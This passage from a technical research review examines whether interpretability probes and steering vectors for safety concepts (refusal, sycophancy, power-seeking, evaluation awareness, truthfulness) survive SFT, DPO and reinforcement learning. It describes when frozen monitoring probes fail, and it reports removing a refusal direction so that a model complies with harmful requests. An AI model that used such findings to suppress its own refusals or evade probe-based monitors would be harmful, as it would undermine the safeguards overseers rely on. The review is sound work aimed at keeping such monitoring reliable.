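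The stability after RLVR doesn't depend entirely on that starting point. Three of the other reinforcement learning runs began from base models, and their coordinates mixed less than those of the ProRL model. But the activation analysis includes only one SFT run, a heavy one, so it can't show what a short SFT run on a narrow task would do.

The source of the training text also differs. In their ICML paper, Huan and colleagues argue that on-policy training limits drift, whether the training is reinforcement learning or supervised learning. Chan and colleagues' SFT model learned from another model's answers, so its drift may reflect whose answers it copied. Their PSR model provides weak evidence for this. PSR trains only on the model's own correct answers, which makes it close to SFT on self-written text, and its map scored 0.81 on mathematics and 0.98 on MMLU-Pro. The evidence is weak because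 there is no matching run that trains the same starting model on another model's answers.

News topics are also easy to probe for. An article about football contains dozens of words that reveal its topic, so a probe can miss some of them and still classify the article correctly. An honest answer and a dishonest one may differ by only a few words, so a deception probe has less to rely on. Success with news topics after RLVR is therefore poor evidence that a deception probe would still work.

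### Four models trained both ways

Elcock and colleagues avoid the largest of these problems by starting SFT and GRPO from the same four instruction-tuned models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model separately on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and TACO, a set of programming problems. SFT trained the models to reproduce the reference solutions, while GRPO rewarded correct answers on MATH and the share of tests passed on TACO.

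They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour related to alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking. With four models, this gives 60 results per method, each averaged over the two training tasks. They counted a behaviour as equivalent only if a statistical test placed the change within 5 percentage points in either direction.

| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
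| Shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Equivalent | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Indeterminate | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

SFT changed behaviour about three times as much as GRPO, but the changes were not mostly harmful. Of the 60 results, 28 rose, 30 fell and two stayed the same. The three shifts under GRPO were all in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

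To look for matching changes in the activations, Elcock and colleagues chose seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. Corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown. For each concept they did the following:

1. They collected pairs of similar texts that differed in the concept, such as a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic continuation.
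2. They recorded the activation at the last input token, before the model began its answer.
3. They chose the layer at which the two classes were easiest to separate.
4. They measured the distance between the class means in the trained model and divided it by the distance in the starting model.

SFT reduced the distances for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while the distances for stereotyping and coordination were comparatively stable. GRPO largely preserved all of these distances. Because both methods started from the same models and used the same problems, this comparison is better evidence of a difference between them than Chan and colleagues' two pairs.

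The training settings still differed. SFT had a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on MATH and 10⁻⁵ on TACO, while GRPO had a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and SFT took about twice as many steps. If the SFT learning rate decayed to zero, SFT could move a weight four to five times as far as GRPO on MATH and about twice as far on TACO. These gaps are much smaller than the 12-fold to 35-fold gaps in the two studies that used the 47,000 mathematics problems, but they could account for some of the drift. GRPO also had a small KL penalty, which plain SFT lacked. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination with only one random seed.

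### Did changes in separation track changes in behaviour?

Across the trained checkpoints, changes in class separation correlated with changes in the matching behaviour for all seven concepts. The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking, and it was 0.81 for refusal. Changes in separation therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in how much coordination changed, and about nine-tenths for power-seeking.

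The correlations were negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so wider separation went with worse behaviour. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the direction may encode the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural metric may run the opposite way. Only the second suggestion can explain the negative correlations, because the distance between two class means is the same whichever mean is subtracted from the other. There is also no clear reason to expect that a model that distinguishes power-seeking less sharply would seek power either more or less often. The correlations are good evidence that separation and behaviour change together, but an auditor couldn't have predicted from the separation alone whether behaviour would improve or worsen.

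The training method could also explain the correlation between separation and behaviour. SFT changed both activations and behaviour more than GRPO did, so pooling the two methods would produce a correlation even if separation had no influence on behaviour. The confidence intervals are about as wide as one would expect from 20 checkpoints per concept, and these checkpoints came from only four starting models.

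During SFT, sycophancy changed early and then partly recovered, but the activations moved further from the starting model at every checkpoint. Probes trained on the starting model may therefore work poorly even on a model that has returned to its old behaviour.

### What a separation ratio leaves out

Elcock and colleagues computed a new difference of means in the trained model and reported the ratio of its length to the length before training. This ratio doesn't measure the angle between the two differences or the score of a frozen probe. If the difference was (2, 0) before training and (0, 2) after it, the ratio is 1, which looks like perfect preservation. But a frozen probe that reads the first coordinate can no longer separate the class means.

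For a probe along the old difference of means, the share of the original gap that remains is

(separation ratio) × (cosine between the old and new differences)

If the ratio is 1.2 and the cosine is 0.8, 96% of the gap remains (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Adding the cosine to the study would take little work, because it needs only the two difference vectors already used to compute the ratio.

The ratio also doesn't measure the scatter within each class or any shift common to both classes. GRPO's ratios close to 1 rule out severe compression, but not rotation or shift.

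### Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Elcock and colleagues also varied how strongly SFT held the model to its original outputs. They added a penalty to the SFT loss, equal to β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B at three values of β. The table covers 112 separate behavioural results from these two models.

| β | Mean absolute change, in percentage points | Shifted | Equivalent |
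|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change. Activations also changed less under stronger penalties. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the refusal ratio rose from 0.87 at the weakest penalty to 0.92 at the stronger ones. The penalty pulled the model back towards its starting point even when a change was an improvement, so it also removed some of the benefits of SFT.

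This part of the study is the most useful for explaining the gap between the methods, because the penalised and plain runs used the same examples and learning rate. It supports the argument in *RL's Razor* that closeness to the original outputs matters more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. However, a strong penalty may also have reduced drift by making the models learn less of the task.

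GRPO's average of 1.53 is lower still, but it isn't directly comparable with 2.29. It covers four models, and it averages the results of mathematics and programming training before taking the absolute value, so a rise after one partly cancels a fall after the other.

### Probes for truthfulness, deception and harmfulness

Tests of frozen probes for safety concepts have given mixed results, which don't clearly favour reinforcement learning. Tsatsos's probes for unsafe requests kept almost all of their AUROC on distilled models, which had been through heavy SFT. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe lost 15 percentage points of accuracy after GRPO. These two studies used different concepts, models and measures, so they don't establish that SFT is the safer method. A shift in a probe's scores can lower its accuracy without changing its AUROC, which may also explain why Chan and colleagues' news probe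 did badly on a distilled model while Tsatsos's probes did well.

*Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance* (Rahman, Gurugubelli et al., 2026) fitted new probes to the layers of each mathematics model and found that probe accuracy tended to be higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that some information was easier to decode after reinforcement learning, but results from new probes don't show whether frozen probes would also read the model better.

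*Grokking in multi probe DPO*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a more suitable design. Its author read each of 11 checkpoints from a DPO run, including the starting point, with both the original probes and a freshly fitted one. The post also describes an error that could invalidate any frozen-probe test. The software silently failed to load the trained adapter, so the "trained" model's outputs were identical to the starting model's, which invalidated about ten hours of evaluations. A frozen probe would have appeared to survive training perfectly, because it would have been reading the starting model again. Comparing the two models' outputs on one input is enough to catch the error.

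No published study appears to have trained one copy of a model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, brought both to similar skill at the task, and applied the same frozen probe for truthfulness, deception or harmfulness to each. Nor has anyone separated the effect of reinforcement learning on such a probe from the effect of training on the model's own answers. That would require a third copy, trained with SFT on self-written solutions.

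Much of the material for this test already exists. Chan and colleagues released their code and models, and Elcock and colleagues trained four models with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then extracted directions for seven concepts from each. Applying the starting models' directions to the trained models' activations would give the missing AUROCs, and keeping the old thresholds would show how many false alarms an auditor would get.

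## Which stage of post-training moves concept directions most?

In OLMo 3, an open model family, the direction for one safety-related concept turned by about 34° to 44° between the base model and the end of SFT, and by less than 4° during the DPO and reinforcement learning that followed. Most other stage-by-stage measurements also show the largest change at SFT. But developers usually run reinforcement learning last, on a model that SFT has already changed, so these comparisons don't show that reinforcement learning would have moved the directions less than SFT from the same starting point.

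### Models with a checkpoint after every stage

Few developers publish the intermediate checkpoints needed to compare stages. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), as an exception. Ai2 also applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to make its Tülu models, which allow the same comparison.

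OLMo 3 has several lines of training from one base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes them for the 7-billion-parameter size:

| Line | Training after the base model |
|---|---|
| Think | SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning |
| Instruct | The Think line's SFT, then more SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning |
| RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |

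The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints reflects everything about the stage between them, including its data, learning rate and length as well as its method.

### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a prompt comes from a test rather than an ordinary user. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tracked it in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final Think model.

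The study used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one framed it as a real user's request and the other as an evaluation. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the evaluation prompt's last-token activation from the user prompt's, then averaged the 16 differences to get a direction. They refitted the directions this way at every stage.

To check that the directions generalised, the researchers used them to separate honesty-benchmark prompts from real chatbot conversations. The base model's direction already partly separated the two. The AUROC rose clearly after SFT and then levelled off.

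The table shows how far the direction moved from the base model's and how often a judge model found some sign of evaluation awareness in the model's own text.

| Stage | 7B: cosine with base | 7B: texts showing awareness | 32B: cosine with base | 32B: texts showing awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.9% |
| SFT | 0.72 | 3.7% | 0.83 | 3.4% |
| DPO | 0.72 | 2.5% | 0.83 | 3.8% |
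| Think | 0.72 | 3.2% | 0.83 | 6.1% |

The directions from the three later stages had pairwise cosines of at least 0.998, so they differed by at most 3.6°. If the distance between the class means also stayed the same, a probe fitted after SFT and then frozen would separate the class means in the Think model by at least 99.8% of the original gap.

A probe could still need a new threshold, because cosine similarity can't detect the kind of constant shift that the experiments with added vectors suggest RLVR produces.

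In the larger model, the share of texts showing awareness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% during the reinforcement learning stage, while the direction hardly turned. But these percentages depend heavily on the judge's instructions. With a looser rubric, the judge scored 57% to 67% of the texts as positive at every stage after the base model.

### Could the fitting method inflate the agreement?

Using the same 16 pairs at every stage probably raises the cosines. An average over so few prompts reflects some accidental features of their wording, and two closely related models process those features similarly. The directions from two stages therefore agree partly because they come from the same prompts.

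Suppose a share f of each direction's squared length comes from such accidents, both models represent them identically, and they are at right angles to the concept. If the concept directions themselves have a cosine of c, the measured cosine is

(1 − f)c + f

If accidents of the shared prompts make up half of the squared length (f = 0.5), a measured cosine of 0.998 corresponds to a true cosine of 0.996. If f = 0.9, the true cosine is still 0.98. For the true cosine to be as low as 0.80, f would have to be about 0.99. Shared prompts alone therefore can't easily explain the agreement among the later stages.

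The same correction is larger for the base model. With f = 0.5, a measured cosine of 0.72 would mean a true cosine of 0.44, so the shared prompts may hide part of the change during SFT.

The chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, could have the opposite effect. The study formatted prompts with each model's official template but used "direct generation" for the base model, and it is unclear whether the base model's prompts had a template when the researchers built its direction. If they didn't, the last token was an ordinary word in the base model and a template marker in the others, and some of the 44° would come from reading a different token.

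The pairs also use similar phrases to signal a test, so the direction may partly represent words such as "evaluator". A stable direction for those words would be less interesting than one for the model's recognition of a test. The study doesn't report a baseline cosine between two directions fitted on the same checkpoint, and it gives cosines only at the layer where the probe worked best.

### Recall and truth in refitted probes

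Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested OLMo-2-7B at each stage of training on their recall task, in which the model must remember which item belongs with which name. They counted its mistakes and probed its activations for the right answer.

The base model got 194 of 400 questions wrong. After SFT it got 58 wrong, after DPO 49, and after RLVR 48. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The correlation between the probe's ranking of the possible answers and the model's own ranking also rose, from 0.367 to 0.667.

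The largest change in these results came at SFT, but the results don't show how far any direction turned. The base model's probe accuracy of 0.787 was well above its success rate of 52%, so much of the information was present before SFT. SFT may have made it easier to read with a probe and easier for the model to use. Other researchers can't yet fully check the numbers, because the public release lacks some of the raw data and code behind the stage comparison.

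*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found a similar pattern for truth in OLMo 3. The probes read the last token of short factual statements, half of which had a wrong answer swapped in. The researchers used the same template for the base model and the later checkpoints, which avoids the uncertainty in the evaluation-awareness study. The table gives probe error (1 − AUROC).

| Model | Training labels | Base | Later checkpoints |
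|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 7B | 1 million | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| 32B | 1 million | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

With a million labels, the errors of the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were within 0.002 of each other, so the whole gain was already present after SFT. With only 1,000 labels, DPO further lowered the smaller model's error from 0.16 to 0.14, but it made no such difference in the larger model.

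Post-training as a whole changed these probes much less than pretraining did. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error with a million labels fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model. That drop is more than ten times the later improvement of 0.015. SFT may have only a small effect on a concept that a model mostly learns from ordinary text, even when SFT is the most important stage of post-training.

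### Reinforcement learning without SFT

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the frozen-probe drop from 0.864 to 0.714 on public checkpoints from the RL-Zero line. Ai2 trained these by applying GRPO on coding problems directly to the OLMo 3 base model. The model had never been through SFT, so SFT can't have contributed to this change.

Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the recall task itself also fell, from 0.590 to 0.510 with ten names in the prompt. Each accuracy was measured over 300 trials, so the drop is about two standard errors.

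Ravulapalli and Chadha report that a refitted probe showed no trend over these steps, which would mean that the answer stayed equally easy to decode while the model used it less well. But this conflicts with their comparison of refitted and frozen probes, in which the refitted probe's score fell to 0.792 (p = 0.012). The number of checkpoints may explain some of the conflict. The first analysis seems to have used five, which is too few for anything but an unbroken rise or fall to reach the usual level of significance. The p-values in the second imply that it used seven. Decodability probably did fall, though by less than the frozen probe's accuracy.

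The result shows that reinforcement learning can make an old probe unreliable even without SFT. It doesn't show whether SFT on the same base model would have made the probe less reliable still, because Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't apply a frozen probe across the stages of OLMo-2.

Reinforcement learning can also have a clear effect after SFT and DPO. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured the Tülu 3.1 models with RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. RankMe converts the singular values of an activation matrix into shares that sum to 1, then takes the exponential of the shares' entropy. Two equal shares give a value of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

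RankMe fell steadily throughout the RLVR stage, unlike in SFT and DPO, so the activations became concentrated in fewer dimensions. This might have little effect on a concept that lies along a strong direction, and more on a probe that depends on weak ones. RankMe doesn't show which directions weakened relative to the others, so its fall is compatible with the evaluation-awareness direction staying nearly constant in OLMo 3.

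### Truthfulness and refusal

In Llama-3.1-8B, post-training clearly moved only one of the truthfulness and refusal directions, although developers use it both to make models more truthful and to make them refuse harmful requests.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the base model with a Tülu model that had been through SFT only and with Meta's Instruct model, which had been through Meta's full post-training. Different developers trained these two models separately from the same base, so the difference between them doesn't measure what DPO or reinforcement learning adds to SFT.

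For truthfulness, Du and colleagues showed each model two true and two false statements with their labels, followed by a new statement to judge. They computed each model's truthfulness direction as the difference of means between true and false statements at the last token. The directions from the three models were very similar. They then fitted a probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, so this is both a frozen-probe test and a test on new topics.

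| Test statements | SFT model: own probe | SFT model: base probe | Instruct: own probe | Instruct: base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.0% | 93.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

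On average, the frozen probe was slightly more accurate than the model's own probe, by 0.7 percentage points on the SFT model and 0.6 on the Instruct model. Ignoring sign, the individual gaps averaged 0.8 points on the SFT model and 2.2 on the Instruct model. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also steered the later models' true-or-false answers about as well as their own directions did.

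This is some of the best evidence that a safety-related probe can still work after post-training, but the result may not extend to truthfulness in ordinary conversation. At the last token, the model is about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction may partly represent the choice between those two words. The examples in the prompt also give all three models the same task in the same format, which removes one of the main differences between a base model and a chat model.

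Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They removed this direction from the activations to suppress refusal of 100 harmful requests, and added it to cause refusal of 100 harmless ones.

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
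| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. In the SFT model, it couldn't suppress refusal but did provoke refusal of 85% of harmless requests, so it kept some of its influence. Even with its own direction removed, the SFT model still refused 79% of harmful requests, so the base direction's failure to suppress refusal there is weak evidence that the direction had moved.

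The SFT model's direction worked much better on the Instruct model, even though the two models came from different developers. SFT alone seems to produce a refusal direction much like the one in a fully trained model. This again suggests that the first stage of post-training has the largest effect.

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer from post-trained models to base models, but not from base models to post-trained models. Their main results table covers only transfers to post-trained models. For transfers to base models, they also cite an earlier post by Kissane and colleagues (2024), who successfully used an instruct model's refusal direction in the base model.

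The difference between the two concepts probably comes from what the base model could already do. It can separate true statements from false ones, so post-training can build on a working direction. But it refuses only about a fifth of harmful requests, so a refusal direction fitted on the base model may mostly represent harmful subject matter rather than the decision to refuse.

The cosine between the base and later refusal directions was very low, but the method could have lowered it. Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the direction that worked best in each model, so the cosine may compare directions from different layers. The steering results are better evidence that the base direction isn't a usable substitute for the later ones.

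### DPO and RLHF

In 2024, an early study of preference training by Lee and colleagues suggested that a model's behaviour can change while its old directions stay in place. They examined how DPO makes a model less toxic. As Du and colleagues summarise it, the model kept the vectors that promote toxic text but learned many small offsets, spread across the network, that bypass them.

A probe or steering vector could remain usable after such a change because the direction it depends on is still there. However, the offsets could move the activations past a frozen probe's threshold. The refusals that returned after SFT in Glass and colleagues' experiment are a similar case.

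The later stage-by-stage results also suggest that DPO has little effect after SFT. In OLMo 3 it barely rotated the evaluation-awareness direction, and in OLMo-2 it left probe accuracy for recall almost unchanged. The main exception is the truth probe in the 7-billion-parameter model, which had lower error after DPO, but only when labels were scarce.

None of these comparisons isolates RLHF with a learned reward model. The last stage of the Tülu 3.1 and OLMo-2 models is RLVR. Du and colleagues' Instruct model combines several methods, and Meta reports that Llama 3 went through repeated rounds of SFT and DPO, with a reward model selecting answers for training. Glass and colleagues used PPO with a reward model, but they tested whether a weight edit would last, not how far training turns a direction.

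Results from RLVR may not carry over to RLHF. In RLVR, a checker for mathematical answers rewards correctness, while the preference model in RLHF also rewards tone, caution and agreement with the user. Those rewards are directly relevant to refusal and sycophancy, so RLHF could move the directions for these concepts more than RLVR does.

### Reinforcement learning comes last

The order of the stages could produce the pattern in OLMo 3 even if every method had the same effect. Suppose post-training as a whole moves a direction towards a position 44° away, and each stage covers 95% of the remaining angle. The first stage turns the direction by 41.8°. The second turns it by only 2.1°, so the directions before and after it have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Whichever method came first would therefore appear to be responsible for nearly all the change.

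There are practical reasons to expect SFT to move concept directions more than reinforcement learning does. SFT is usually the first stage to teach a base model the chat format, and any method that came first would have to teach at least some of it. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model already answers questions and refuses harmful requests, so there is less to change. The stages also differ in size. Going by the figures in *WildTrace*, OLMo 3 7B had about thirteen SFT samples for every reinforcement learning sample.

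Whatever their cause, the small angles after SFT are still useful to an auditor who wants to fit a probe on an SFT checkpoint and use it on the finished model. In OLMo 3, the stages after SFT moved the evaluation-awareness direction very little. The auditor can't assume the same for a probe fitted on the base model.

OLMo 3 can be used to compare SFT and RL without the effect of which came first. The Think line's SFT checkpoint and the RL-Zero models come from the same base model, and each has been through only one kind of post-training. A researcher could fit probes on the base model and apply them unchanged to both, using the same prompts and template. The training runs would still differ in their data and learning rates.

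## Do steering vectors still work after training?

Steering vectors often keep some of their effect after further training. A vector fitted on a distilled reasoning model still reduced reflection in two successors trained with reinforcement learning, and vectors trained on three base models kept 55% to 94% of their benefit in the instruction-tuned versions. But a direction that strongly controlled a cognitive bias in one Llama model had almost no effect in a related distilled model, even though the bias was still easy to decode there. No published study appears to have tested the same steering vector on two copies of a model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning.

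### Why steering can fail where a probe succeeds

A probe's score depends only on the activation at one layer. A steering vector has to pass through all the later layers before it affects the text. Let f be a measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request. For a small strength α, adding αv to an activation h changes f by about

α(g·v)

where g is the gradient of f with respect to h. The gradient captures how the later layers respond to a small push in each direction. Training can change g even if the activations at this layer stay the same. If g ends up at right angles to v, a frozen probe works as before but the steering vector does nothing.

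A steering vector's effect can depend on the layers after it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector to improve a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics when added just before the last layer. When they added it after that layer instead, it lost part of its benefit and did only about as well as a vector trained for that position. Cai and colleagues suggest that their constant vectors did worse near the output because too few layers remain there to turn a constant addition into effects that depend on the context. The training signal there was about as strong as in earlier layers, so it doesn't explain the drop.

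Training can also change the right strength for a steering vector. Each block of the network normalises its input, so the vector's effect depends on its length relative to the activation's length. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by about 27°. If training doubles the activation's length, the same vector turns it by only about 14°.

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an extreme example. One of its methods applied a steering vector at every answer token during training, but the trained model performed best without it, presumably because the weights had learned to produce the vector's effect.

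### Reading and steering favour different directions

The directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared have the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. Raising λ moves the direction from the discriminant to the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of their three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, steering worked best at or closer to the difference of means than probing did.

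Steering vectors and probes also transform differently when the activation space changes. Suppose training replaces every activation h with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. A steering vector v is added to an activation, so it should become Mv. A probe with weights w has to give the same score as before, so its weights should become (M⁻¹)ᵀw.

For example, let the probe and the steering vector both be (1, 1), and let training double the second coordinate of every activation. The steering vector should become (1, 2) and the probe (1, 0.5). They started out identical but should now point 37° apart. If training only rotates the space, the same rule works for both.

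Sadeghi and Becker used these rules to transfer directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred difference-of-means vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own vector. This share was smaller than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases.

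This is a tendency rather than a firm result. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. AUROCs near 1 also make probes look better preserved than they are. When the AUROCs are converted to a measure of class separation, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it, which still exceeded the share of the steering effect that was kept in nine cases. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral text. The models also come from different developers, so the comparison applies to two versions of one model only by analogy.

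### A backtracking vector from a base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a steering vector that worked only after training. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops ("Wait…") and tries another approach. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from it by SFT on reasoning traces.

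They built the vector in four steps:

1. They had the distilled model write reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked.
2. They ran these traces through the base model and recorded its activations at layer 10.
3. They averaged the activations at tokens about 8 to 13 places before each backtracking sentence, usually at the start of the previous sentence.
4. They subtracted the average over comparable positions throughout the traces.

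Because the tokens come before the backtracking, the vector can't simply represent the word "Wait" in the text. Ward and colleagues built a second vector the same way from the distilled model's activations.

Both vectors made the distilled model backtrack much more, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.74.

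In the formula above, v was similar in the two models, but g·v was near zero in the base model and large in the distilled one. The base model already represented something that tends to come before backtracking, and SFT changed the later layers so that this representation affected the output. Training can therefore give an existing direction a new effect, so a vector that does nothing in the starting model may not be harmless in the trained one. The opposite happened with refusal, where the base model's direction had almost no effect on Meta's Instruct model.

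Several checks support this account. The vector from the base model had a much larger effect on backtracking than the mean activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of the activation, or vectors for two other kinds of reasoning step. The vector also didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but" when Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the model's output matrix, so its effect must come from later layers. But noise alone also produced some extra backtracking, which suggests the distilled model is easily pushed into it.

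The same direction made a poor probe. It was active throughout the traces, and its strength didn't correspond cleanly to where the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They tested what it may represent, such as uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. Steering with this direction worked even though probing with it didn't, so a good result on one test isn't evidence of a good result on the other.

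Counting words such as "wait" also somewhat overstates the effect of steering at high strengths. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences with these keywords as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the highest strength listed. When the researchers read keyword matches themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking.

The result covers a single model. It shows that SFT can give a representation a new use, but not whether reinforcement learning would do the same. The text may also explain part of the difference between the models. If each model was continuing its own writing, the base model's text contained fewer half-finished arguments to reconsider.

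### A bias direction that stopped steering

The clearest failure involves a close relative of the same distilled model. For *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 test items covering 11 categories of cognitive bias, such as framing and ignoring base rates. Each item has a tempting wrong answer, and the lure rate is the share of items on which the model gives that answer.

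The study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. It also tested Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and off. The lure rate was 33.2% for the Llama Instruct model and 25.5% for the distilled one. For OLMo 3 at 32 billion parameters, it was 19.6% for Instruct and 0.4% for Think. A low lure rate doesn't mean the model is right, because it can give a wrong answer other than the lure.

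The main steering test used the direction of a linear probe fitted to activations from before the model began its answer. This direction was added at a fixed strength throughout generation, on the three categories where the models were most vulnerable. In the Llama Instruct model, the lure rate rose steadily from 31% at a strength of +5 to 69% at −5, and every output stayed coherent. In the distilled model, steering was tested at four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. The lure rate fluctuated with no consistent trend, and its range at layer 31 was 5 percentage points.

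A linear probe could still decode the bias in the distilled model. Liu and Sreedhar then steered only the span containing the final answer, which also had no effect.

### Was it the direction, the strength or the token position?

One possible cause is the direction, which came from a probe. Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness probes were weak steering vectors, so a difference of means might have worked better here. Also, Meta and DeepSeek trained the two Llama models separately from the same base model, so the result doesn't show what distillation would do to a direction in the Instruct model.

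The choice of layer may have contributed, since Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and layer 31 leaves almost no later computation to act on the vector. Ward and colleagues successfully steered this same distilled model at layer 10, so added vectors can change its output. But their vector made the model write "Wait", which is easier than changing the conclusion of a long argument.

A steering strength that works in one model can be far too weak in another. Liu and Sreedhar used the same scale in both Llama models and describe their follow-up on the final answer as uncalibrated. In that follow-up, the vector barely changed the distilled model's predictions when they measured its effect on the prompt. The vector's failure to change the answer is therefore weak evidence, because the scale may have been too small to have much effect anywhere.

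A fairer comparison would match the vectors' side effects on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. They had to steer Gemma at about a tenth of the strength they used for the other two models, because its activation vectors are much longer.

The token position is at least as plausible a cause. The probe direction came from a point just before the answer. An instruction-tuned model may settle on an answer soon after that point, but a distilled model first writes a long chain of thought, in which it can check and change the answer it first favored. Steering every token doesn't solve this if the concept has a different direction in the middle of the chain of thought. In Qwen3-8B, Liu and Sreedhar found that directions fitted before the answer didn't transfer between the thinking and non-thinking templates, so a change of format can stop a direction from working even when the weights are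 the same.

We can't tell from these results which of the three failed. Liu and Sreedhar claim only that a fixed direction at this scale can lose control while the bias remains decodable. They leave open whether calibrated strengths, several layers at once, or nonlinear methods would work. It is also hard to settle the question with the OLMo models, because a Think model's lure rate of 0.4% is already too low for steering to reduce it much.

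### A reflection vector after reinforcement learning

The best evidence on steering after reinforcement learning comes from *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a study aimed at finding a better vector for reducing needless reflection. The researchers fitted the vector on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, then applied it unchanged to Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B. They present these as related models of the same architecture, but both were made by training that distilled model with reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests whether a vector fitted before such training still works after it.

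The vector is the difference between activations at the start of paragraphs where the model reflects or changes approach and activations at the start of ordinary paragraphs. Zhuang and colleagues found 541 candidate paragraphs by searching for words such as "wait" and "verify". They regenerated the text from each point ten times and kept the 36 points where the behaviour recurred at least eight times. They also removed four directions related to the content of the questions. During generation, they subtracted the vector at layer 20 of 28, at the start of paragraphs where the model reflected or changed approach.

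| Model | Accuracy, 500 mathematics problems | Reflection words per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B (source of the vector) | 60.8% → 78.4% | 25 → 11 |
| DeepScaleR | 72.6% → 81.2% | 27 → 14 |
| Nemotron, after the long ProRL run | 66.2% → 81.6% | 46 → 35 |

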